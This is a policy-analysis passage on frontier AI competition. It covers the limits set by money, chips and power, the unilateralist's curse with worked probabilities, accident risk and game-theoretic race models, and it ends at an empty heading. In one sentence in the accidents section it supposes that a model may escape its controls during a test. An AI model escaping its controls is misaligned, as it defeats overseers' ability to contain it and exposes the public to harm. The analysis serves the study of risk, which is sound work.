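Prices and delays help to show whether money, chips or power is in short supply. When money is short, lenders charge more and chips go unsold. When chips are short, the price of renting them rises and customers who can pay have to wait. When power is short, finished chips sit in storage because data centres lack the electricity to run them.

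Money did not limit Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, investors had committed nearly $50 billion in debt, about $35 billion for Google's AI chips (TPUs) and $15 billion for data centres at five sites.

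Broadcom, which supplies the chips with Google, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of those loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the guaranteed chip debt but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Part of that difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also first in line for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for a developer whose suppliers profit from its growth and will guarantee its debts, but it may not hold for a start-up without such a guarantor.

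The Information presents the opposite view in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, where it describes capital rather than compute as the main bottleneck. These firms rent out AI chips and must raise money to buy them, so they would notice a shortage of capital early. Both accounts can be true if money is plentiful for a few leading laboratories but scarce for smaller firms.

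Investors became more nervous in the autumn. In *Madness and mayhem*, Azhar (2026) described a correction in AI companies that began in early November, but called it a "flight to quality, not a collapse" and noted that spending was still rising. He sees the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI as the most vulnerable. A downturn of this kind would hurt the weakest developers first, so it would probably shrink the frontier group before it slowed the leader.

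Chips look like the tighter limit for the leaders. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was falling behind demand, leaving paying customers with usage limits and outages. The company's $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter suggests the shortage continued. Epoch AI found that in 2025 chip makers had enough processors but were short of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which connect the processors and feed them data.

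Leading developers' demand for AI chips is growing faster than supply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If one laboratory bought a tenth of all new computing power and increased its purchases fourfold each year, it would need more than the whole supply after five years. The leaders must therefore eventually slow the growth of their purchases to match that of supply. Until they do, each chip they buy is one that a smaller developer cannot have. A chip shortage therefore limits smaller developers directly, unlike high borrowing costs at a single company.

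Companies that own AI chips influence who gets to use them. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A newcomer increasingly has to rent compute from a company that trains its own models or has invested in a developer that does.

Electricity is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing, sites with a large power connection, permits and completed grid work are scarce. Anthropic worked with several developers who already controlled five such sites, totalling 1.43 gigawatts. A company with enough money can therefore get power, but only from those who secured it years earlier.

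This evidence suggests that the frontier group will stay small or shrink over the next year or two. The rankings are consistent with that. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in July 2026, but by late November the top four developers were all American. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and a single good release could reverse the change.

### How far the projection depends on its assumptions

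The table changes one assumption of the worked example at a time, starting today. The leader's advantage is its effective compute divided by the follower's.

| Assumption | Lag in three years | Leader's advantage in three years | Time for the follower to reach today's frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.1 years | 280 times | 1.7 years |
| Leader's spending grows 4 times a year | 2.3 years | 1,300 times | 1.7 years |
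| Leader's spending stops growing | 1.7 years | 20 times | 1.7 years |
| Follower's spending also grows 2.4 times a year | 1.1 years | 20 times | 1.1 years |
| Follower's efficiency grows 3 times a year, leader's 6 | 2.9 years | 2,200 times | 2.7 years |
| Follower can always download a model four months behind the leader | 4 months | 2.4 times | 4 months |

The leader's rate of spending does not affect the last column. A boom or a crash in AI investment could change who leads, but it would not by itself stop a follower with a steady $50 million from reaching today's frontier in under two years. Only cutting the follower's budget or keeping better methods and cheaper chips away from it would delay that date.

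Lag in years can also be misleading, because the same lag is a much larger gap in effective compute when the leader's compute is growing quickly. If the leader's spending grows fourfold a year instead of 2.4-fold, the lag after three years is only about two months longer, but the leader's advantage in effective compute is almost five times as large.

The largest differences come from the last two rows, which depend on how freely methods and models spread. If secrecy halved the follower's yearly efficiency gain, the follower would be delayed by a year. Regular open-weight releases would bring it within months of the leader, whatever its budget. The evidence on this spread is poor because leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of Anthropic's efficiency its rivals share.

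## How to estimate the risk that one actor goes ahead alone

Estimating unilateralist risk requires knowing the number of actors, how likely each one is to misjudge whether to go ahead, and how often they make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues give a formula for actors who judge independently. Real developers share tests, staff and commercial motives, so the formula's answer needs adjusting for them.

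### The basic model

Suppose each of N actors can take a step whose true value to the world is V, which is negative if the step is harmful. No actor knows V. Each forms an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

An actor holds back from a harmful step as long as its error is smaller than −V, the overestimate that would make the step look good. Call the probability of this F(−V), where F gives the chance that an error falls below a certain size. If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

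P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. If V is −1, an actor mistakenly goes ahead only if it overestimates the step's value by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

| Number of actors | Chance that someone goes ahead if V = −1 | If V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
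| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

Each actor in the middle column is right 84 per cent of the time, yet in a group of five, at least one will take the harmful step more often than not. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proved that the risk approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that even the largest error could not make it look good.

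For a given number of actors, the risk depends on the size of the harm relative to the size of the actors' errors. A step with V = −2 is as risky as one with V = −1 that the actors judge twice as accurately. So if five actors halved their errors, perhaps with better safety tests, the risk in the middle column would fall from 58 to 11 per cent. Removing four of the five actors instead would reduce it only to 16 per cent.

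The effect of one more actor also depends on this ratio. At V = −2, each new actor adds about two percentage points to the risk, so the risk is nearly proportional to the number of actors. At V = −1, the second actor adds 13 points but the tenth adds only 3, because one of the first nine would probably have gone ahead anyway.

Well-meaning actors seldom take a step that is clearly disastrous, but the danger may not be clear in advance. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on rare catastrophes. Actors therefore have to rely on theoretical models, and estimates vary widely between models. If the errors in these estimates grow with the stakes, a catastrophic step can be as easy to misjudge as a mildly harmful one.

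Nobody can measure V for a real AI release, so these percentages are better for comparing situations than for forecasting. A record of restraint does not prove that the risk is low. Suppose developers have made ten separate decisions about similar steps and held back every time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is still compatible with each actor having a 26 per cent chance of going ahead. With five such actors, the chance that at least one takes the next step would be 78 per cent.

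### How a careful actor corrects its estimate

An actor's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else holds back. A careful actor therefore assumes that its own estimate of the net benefit is the highest, and goes ahead only if that estimate is well above zero.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero the threshold should be. They assume that the values of possible steps vary around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that all the actors use the same threshold. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors and V = −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 reduces the chance that someone takes the harmful step from 50 to 9 per cent. The higher threshold also prevents some good steps. If V = +1, someone takes the step 94 per cent of the time, compared with almost always when the threshold is zero.

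To set the threshold, an actor has to know roughly how many others could take the step. A laboratory that counts only the companies in public rankings will set its threshold too low, because it overlooks actors with unreleased models or stolen copies.

A bigger difficulty is that people seldom reason this way. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reviews experiments on the winner's curse, a similar mistake that bidders make in auctions. The mistake persists when the stakes are high and among moderately experienced bidders, and fades only among extremely experienced ones. Managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better in the laboratory than students. One explanation is that they rely on rules of thumb at work that they did not apply in the laboratory.

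AI developers have released many models, but they have few earlier cases to learn from when a new dangerous capability appears. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect laboratories to make the correction.

### Deliberating, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. Actors can adjust their own estimates, share their evidence and arguments before deciding, or defer to the group even when they disagree with it.

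Actors can defer by letting one member decide for everyone, following existing laws, or holding a majority vote. If they cannot communicate, each can imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result.

The table compares these rules for five actors with independent errors. The last column is for a beneficial step that does as much good (V = +1) as the harmful step does harm.

| Rule | Chance of the harmful step | Chance of the beneficial step |
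|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | almost 100% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1.13, the best threshold for five | 8% | 95% |
| One member decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All follow the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Every member must approve | almost 0% | 42% |

Voting does nearly as well as pooling all the estimates, and the actors do not have to agree on the reasons. Scientists have shown collective restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

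Each remedy has limits. Sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share, as when laboratories disagree about whether to publish a method. Fully informed people can still disagree. National laws can bind the companies in one country, but whether any company can legally go ahead then depends on the laws of the most permissive country.

Deference also fails if one capable actor refuses to defer. If that actor releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when a step can be reversed, so if releasing a model might be a mistake, it is safer for a company to run it on its own servers, where it can shut off access.

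### When the actors make the same mistakes

Errors are correlated if actors tend to overestimate the same steps. At a correlation of 0, one actor's error does not help predict another's, and at a correlation of 1, their errors are always identical.

If V = −1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance that someone goes ahead from 58 to about 41 per cent for five actors, and from 82 to about 54 per cent for ten. The chance is 16 per cent for a single actor, and would be the same for any number of actors if the correlation were 1.

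The number of developers matters less when they think alike, but consultation also helps less, because developers with the same blind spot cannot correct each other. If five developers follow the average of their estimates, they take the harmful step about 1 per cent of the time when the estimates are independent and about 10 per cent of the time when the estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

Unanimous approval can therefore be weak evidence that a step is safe. A comment under the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people get their opinion on a topic from the same guru. An action the guru supports seems to have a huge majority behind it, but the majority reflects only one judgement.

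No one has directly measured how correlated the judgements of AI laboratories are, but there is evidence about their models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

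The 0.77 figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this measure, two forecasters who always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. But the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more alike, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among more accurate models.

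People still make the release decisions, so the human range may be the better guide for now. The chance that at least one of five actors takes the harmful step is 51 per cent at a correlation of 0.2 and 32 per cent at 0.77. If laboratories increasingly ask similar AI models whether a release is safe, their judgements may become more correlated, which would move the risk from 51 per cent towards 32 per cent. Spiro looked for signs that AI models had already influenced human forecasters and found none, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

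### Who ends up able to act

The basic model assumes that errors average zero, so that optimists and pessimists are equally common. That is doubtful for frontier AI. A company that considers advanced AI too dangerous to build is unlikely to spend billions of dollars building it, so the companies that can take a dangerous step may be mostly optimists.

Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss who should vote. If only those able to take a step can vote, the electorate leaves out everyone who considered the step early, judged it a bad idea and never developed the means to take it.

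Suppose every developer overestimates the value of a release by 0.5 on average. At V = −1, the chance that a single developer goes ahead rises from 16 to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five goes ahead rises from 58 to 84 per cent. Expected profits can have the same effect if they make a release look better to a company than it is for the world.

Selection also weakens the argument that rising costs make the world safer by reducing the number of developers. Suppose ten companies could enter the field, with independent views about a step with V = −1, but the five most pessimistic stay out. The most optimistic company remains, so the chance that someone goes ahead is still 82 per cent, the same as with all ten. It would fall to 58 per cent only if the five stayed out for reasons unrelated to their views, such as a lack of money.

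In practice, optimistic founders and investors are more willing to pay, so the effect of losing five companies probably lies between these two cases. Losing the most reckless developer reduces the risk more than losing a cautious one, even if the cautious one is much larger.

One way to correct for selection is to give outsiders a say, including people the step would affect. But outsiders may lack the information to judge, and giving it to them can itself be dangerous. As a partial solution, Bostrom and colleagues suggest in the 2013 version that scientists who hold a dangerous secret could imagine that a wider group knew it, and ask whether that group would vote to reveal it to everyone else.

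*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build a dangerous technology. The actors with the strongest reason to race ahead are those who fear catastrophe and trust their rivals less than themselves to avoid it. The paper presents this as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the curse, a step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas these actors go ahead because they expect a rival to do it worse.

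The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a fear of this kind. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a hugely powerful chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought Germany was likely to be working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set the British atomic bomb project in motion. He later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. A field of worried developers can therefore still be dangerous if each overestimates the danger from the others.

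### When one actor can spoil a joint restraint

Unlike a release, restraint works only if everyone takes part. Suppose that a pause in AI development has a value of +1 to the world, but any of five developers can end it by carrying on. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the pause does more harm than good. The chance that all five keep to it is 42 per cent, and with ten developers it would be 18 per cent.

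Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution that all the others support. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what is good for the world.

The correction is reversed too. If a developer wants to leave a pause but all the others want to stay, it should consider that it has probably underestimated the benefits of staying.

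In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country could slow this development alone. The partial slowdown later that year tested that claim.

The figures of 42 and 18 per cent apply only if every developer can spoil the pause. A developer two years behind the leaders cannot spoil a six-month pause, because it will not reach the frontier in that time. The longer a pause lasts, the more followers have time to catch up and spoil it. This is one reason a short pause among a few leaders is easier to sustain than a long one.

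### Accidents follow the same formula

A laboratory can also cause harm without deciding to. Someone may steal its model, or the model may escape its controls during a test. If each of N laboratories has an independent chance q of such an accident in a year, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

This formula has the same form as the unilateralist's formula, with 1 − q in place of F(−V). If q is 5 per cent, the yearly risk is 23 per cent with five laboratories and 40 per cent with ten.

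The remedies for misjudgement do not work here, because even if five laboratories agree unanimously to withhold a model, a thief could still steal it from any of them. Better security and containment do help. Halving q would reduce the yearly risk for five laboratories from 23 to 12 per cent.

Merging laboratories helps only if it reduces the number of places where something can go wrong. If five companies merge but keep all their data centres and all the staff with access to the weights, the merged company may be almost as exposed as the separate companies were. Accidents at separate laboratories can also be correlated, for example when an intruder breaks into a cloud provider that several of them use.

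An estimate of the total risk has to include both misjudgement and accident. Suppose five laboratories together have an 11 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model by misjudgement and a 23 per cent chance of losing it by accident. If the two are independent, the chance that the model gets out is 31 per cent. Most of this risk comes from accidents, so in this example better security should come before better deliberation.

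### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American political magazine, planned to publish an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because they believe that only four governments had known the secret until then and that each had decided to keep it. The federal judge who ruled on whether to stop the article put the number of countries with a hydrogen bomb at five (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*).

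A reasonable count of the actors able to build a hydrogen bomb is four or five. As Warren put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." Building one requires a large, advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. Many more people could reveal the design, and nobody knew how many. Morland, who had taken only a few university courses in physics and chemistry, pieced it together in about six months from published articles, visits to weapons plants and interviews with government employees.

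Warren blocked publication in March because he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter about the bomb's design by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had also worked from public sources. Morland's article came out in November. Blocking one person from publishing had not been enough, because at least one other person could publish similar information.

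In the model, such a miscount can greatly change the estimated risk. If V is −2, the chance that at least one of five governments reveals the secret by misjudgement is 11 per cent. Including fifty private researchers who could work it out raises the chance to 72 per cent. A count of frontier laboratories can also be too low when the step is publishing a training method, because outsiders may be able to reconstruct the method from papers and interviews.

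The case also fits the assumption that the actors mean well. The magazine's editor was convinced that the article would benefit the country by encouraging public debate, while the government was convinced that it would help nuclear weapons spread. After reading the evidence from both sides, Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the matter.

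It is still unclear which side was right. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, which he has since revised, Morland (1999) notes that the same five countries were still the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers 24 years after his article. He adds that the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had first told him that millions would suffer, later argued that the article had made weapons design less attractive to talented scientists. Morland is defending his own decision, and the cost of building a hydrogen bomb may explain why no other country had joined the five. If people still dispute the sign of V decades later, a laboratory can hardly be sure of it in the week before a release.

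### Does acting alone do more good than harm?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Society already punishes dissent in many ways, and the essay argues that a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is clearly right, as with weapons technology, it recommends arguing from the specific harms.

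Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history, but they offer several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. In some cases the group was too narrow. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to the papers would probably have voted against the leak, but many people outside the government would have voted for it. The curse may also have been useful in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority.

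If the last reply is right, removing the curse could make things worse where people still defer too much, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the 2013 version. AI companies do not seem to be in that position. Customers and investors reward them for releasing models, so they are mostly under pressure to act. But an employee who wants to report a danger faces pressure from colleagues and contracts to stay silent.

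The 2013 version also warns that better coordination can make powerful groups more powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to society if each boss is quick to leave. A few AI companies that had learned to defer to one another could prevent a reckless release, but they could also agree to hide a problem from the public.

The basic model can show when having more actors helps. Suppose some steps have a value of +1 and the rest −1. Five actors who each follow their own estimate almost never miss a good step, while a single actor misses 16 per cent of them. The five do better overall if more than about 73 per cent of the steps are good. If a harmful step did ten times as much damage as a good one did good, and were just as hard to recognise, over 96 per cent of the steps would have to be good. So the historical record may justify letting lone inventors go ahead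 without justifying the same freedom for steps that could cause a catastrophe.

For some AI releases, even the sign of V is uncertain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of open weights. If a developer withholds a model, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes. In the paper's baseline, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43 years, so withholding delays the defenders longer. One year after an immediate release, the defenders' chance of having the capability is 50 percentage points higher than if the model had been withheld, and the attackers' chance is 39 points higher.

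In Commey's model, casual criminals gain almost the full capability from a release because they would be unlikely to find a substitute on their own, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions, so a laboratory that releases an AI model alone may be correcting the others' excessive caution. To judge whether it is, one has to estimate how soon attackers would have had the capability anyway, which is easier than estimating the overall value of the release.

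Armstrong accepts the theory but points out that many institutions already limit the damage from individual misjudgement. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials test for side effects. A single city could probably afford to spray sulphates into the air, but international negotiation makes it unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he wrote in 2016 that future AI would fit all three categories.

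Whether an AI release resembles the drug molecule depends on whether others can catch a mistake after the developer decides to release. They have that chance if a regulator can delay the launch or the company can switch off its own service. Publishing the weights removes that chance, so the developer's own judgement is the last check.

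## How the number of competitors changes their caution

Unlike an actor caught in the unilateralist's curse, a racing developer may judge a danger correctly and accept it in order to win.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a choice of this kind. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, learned in 1942 that an atomic explosion might make the ocean explode. He first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk, but later decided he would stop only if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

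Adding competitors could make each of them less or more careful. Economic models produce both results, mainly because their assumptions differ about whose system can cause a disaster.

### When only the winner's system matters

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' systems do no harm, because the race is over.

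A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number m measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If m is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If m is 4, it helps only a quarter as much as that.

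Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/m.
- If it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The chance that it would have won is 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

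The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = m/(en)

chance of disaster = 1 − m/(en)

as long as m is below en. Otherwise every team takes full precautions and the chance is zero.

As n grows, a team's expected loss from carelessness shrinks, but its gain does not. In a crowded race, a careless team will probably lose, so its carelessness will probably not harm it. With m = e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. A single team has no competitors and takes full precautions, so the second team adds 50 percentage points to the risk, while the fifth adds only 5.

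Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as the product en, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With five teams, halving the enmity would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 per cent.

The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk, but the most capable team still wins. If everyone's capability is public, the leader considers only its lead over the second team, Δ, and chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1. Extra teams shrink that lead on average, so the leader takes fewer precautions.

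| What teams know | m = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | m = 4, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams do not know whether they are ahead or behind, which Armstrong and colleagues call a surprising result. Without that knowledge, a team cannot tell when cutting corners would change who wins.

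The fall from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent is an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely when there are more teams.

But the exception is narrow. With the same m and e, the formula gives about 3.1 per cent for three or four teams, 4.0 per cent for five and 6.4 per cent for six. Each extra team makes a weak winner less likely but also makes every team less careful, and beyond four teams the second effect is larger.

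### When any developer can cause the disaster

Polborn assumes that every developer brings a product to market, and that any of these products could cause a catastrophe. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Beyond some level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, the technology destroys everyone, so the least restricted product sets the risk for all. If no catastrophe happens, the developers compete for a prize. A developer with looseness x wins with probability

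x^α / (sum of x^α over all developers)

where α measures how decisive an advantage is. At α = 1, a developer twice as strong as its only rival wins two times out of three. At α = 30, it wins almost every time.

A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

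Two developers are the worst case in this model. A single developer would stay at a safe level because it has no rival. When one of N developers loosens its restrictions, its chance of winning rises by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N². This is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The harm a developer would suffer from a catastrophe hardly changes with N, since the catastrophe would kill it however many rivals it had. Each competitor after the second therefore reduces the incentive to loosen restrictions more than it reduces the deterrent.

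In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen, and developers value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. With α = 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42 per cent with two developers to 32 per cent with five.

This result holds under two conditions. First, the prize must not be so attractive that a developer would accept a coin toss between winning it and a catastrophe. If it is, a third competitor can make matters worse. Second, the developers must settle on the safest stable outcome. Maximum recklessness by everyone is also always stable, because no developer can lower the risk by holding back alone.

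Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues mainly because carelessness in Polborn's model can be fatal whether or not the careless developer wins. In the earlier model, carelessness causes a disaster only if the careless team wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows.

The table takes Polborn's example with α = 1 and changes only the source of the catastrophe.

| What causes the catastrophe | Two developers | Five developers |
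|---|---|---|
| Any product past a danger level common to all (Polborn's assumption) | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Any product, each with its own independent chance | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| Only the winner's product | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The middle row shows that competitors can become more careful while the world becomes less safe. Each of five developers has a 1.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for each of two, but the total risk is higher with five. Polborn's optimistic result therefore also depends on assuming that the danger level is the same for everyone, so that five equally loose products are no more dangerous than one.

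*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar split. In its model, each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Gan first assumes that extra laboratories do not add to the total danger at a given pace, so each one is responsible for a smaller share of it. Each laboratory then spends more of its compute on capability as the number of laboratories grows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

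If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the reward for speed peaks at three laboratories and then declines. Total risk still rises with every laboratory up to five, the largest number Gan calculates it for. The percentages are illustrative because Gan fits the model to the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

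### Close races and what rivals know

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the better team always wins, even if its lead is tiny, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a version with two countries. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

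In this model, when capabilities are public knowledge, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close drop precautions to get ahead. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer when it is below. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with an even chance of winning could raise that chance to about 65 per cent by dropping a tenth of all possible precautions.

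They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. This fits the prediction that a state which believes it is behind takes more risks. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But even after learning this, it went on to build over 1,000 by 1965, so mistaken fear cannot explain most of the build-up.

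A close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states whose knowledge grows over time. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower does not use the risky technology until it catches up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it uses the technology while it is still behind, and the danger falls once it catches up.

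There is some experimental evidence that followers gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game that over 300 people played in pairs. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning. Players tended to choose unsafe moves when they were behind and when their opponent had just made one. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.

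The findings about position and imitation come from exploratory analysis, done after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to their rivals than of how much companies would respond to theirs.

In all the models of information described so far, actors cannot respond to a rival's behaviour. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment. When the risk of disaster is low, both race; when it is high, both hold back until safety research catches up; and in between, either outcome is stable. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness can therefore help sustain a long truce,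 even though it can make a single contest more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Sharing discoveries has a stronger effect than revealing how capable a system is. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. With three laboratories, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals.

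### When holding back depends on trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race in which two countries each decide once whether to develop artificial general intelligence at a normal pace or to accelerate. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added danger.

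A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating while its rival does not. If this exceeds c, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off at the normal pace. If c is larger, it is stable for both to hold back, but also for both to accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too.

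Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 16. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little. If c is 25, each country prefers to hold back if it believes its rival is more than 64 per cent likely to do the same. In that case, a way to check on the rival could be enough to prevent the race.

Abraham and colleagues do not model more than two countries, but the second case suggests why the number of competitors matters. A country that thinks its only rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back is confident enough to hold back too. If it has four such rivals who decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 41 per cent. Extra competitors can therefore prevent mutual restraint even if none of them wants a race.

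### How to tell which model fits
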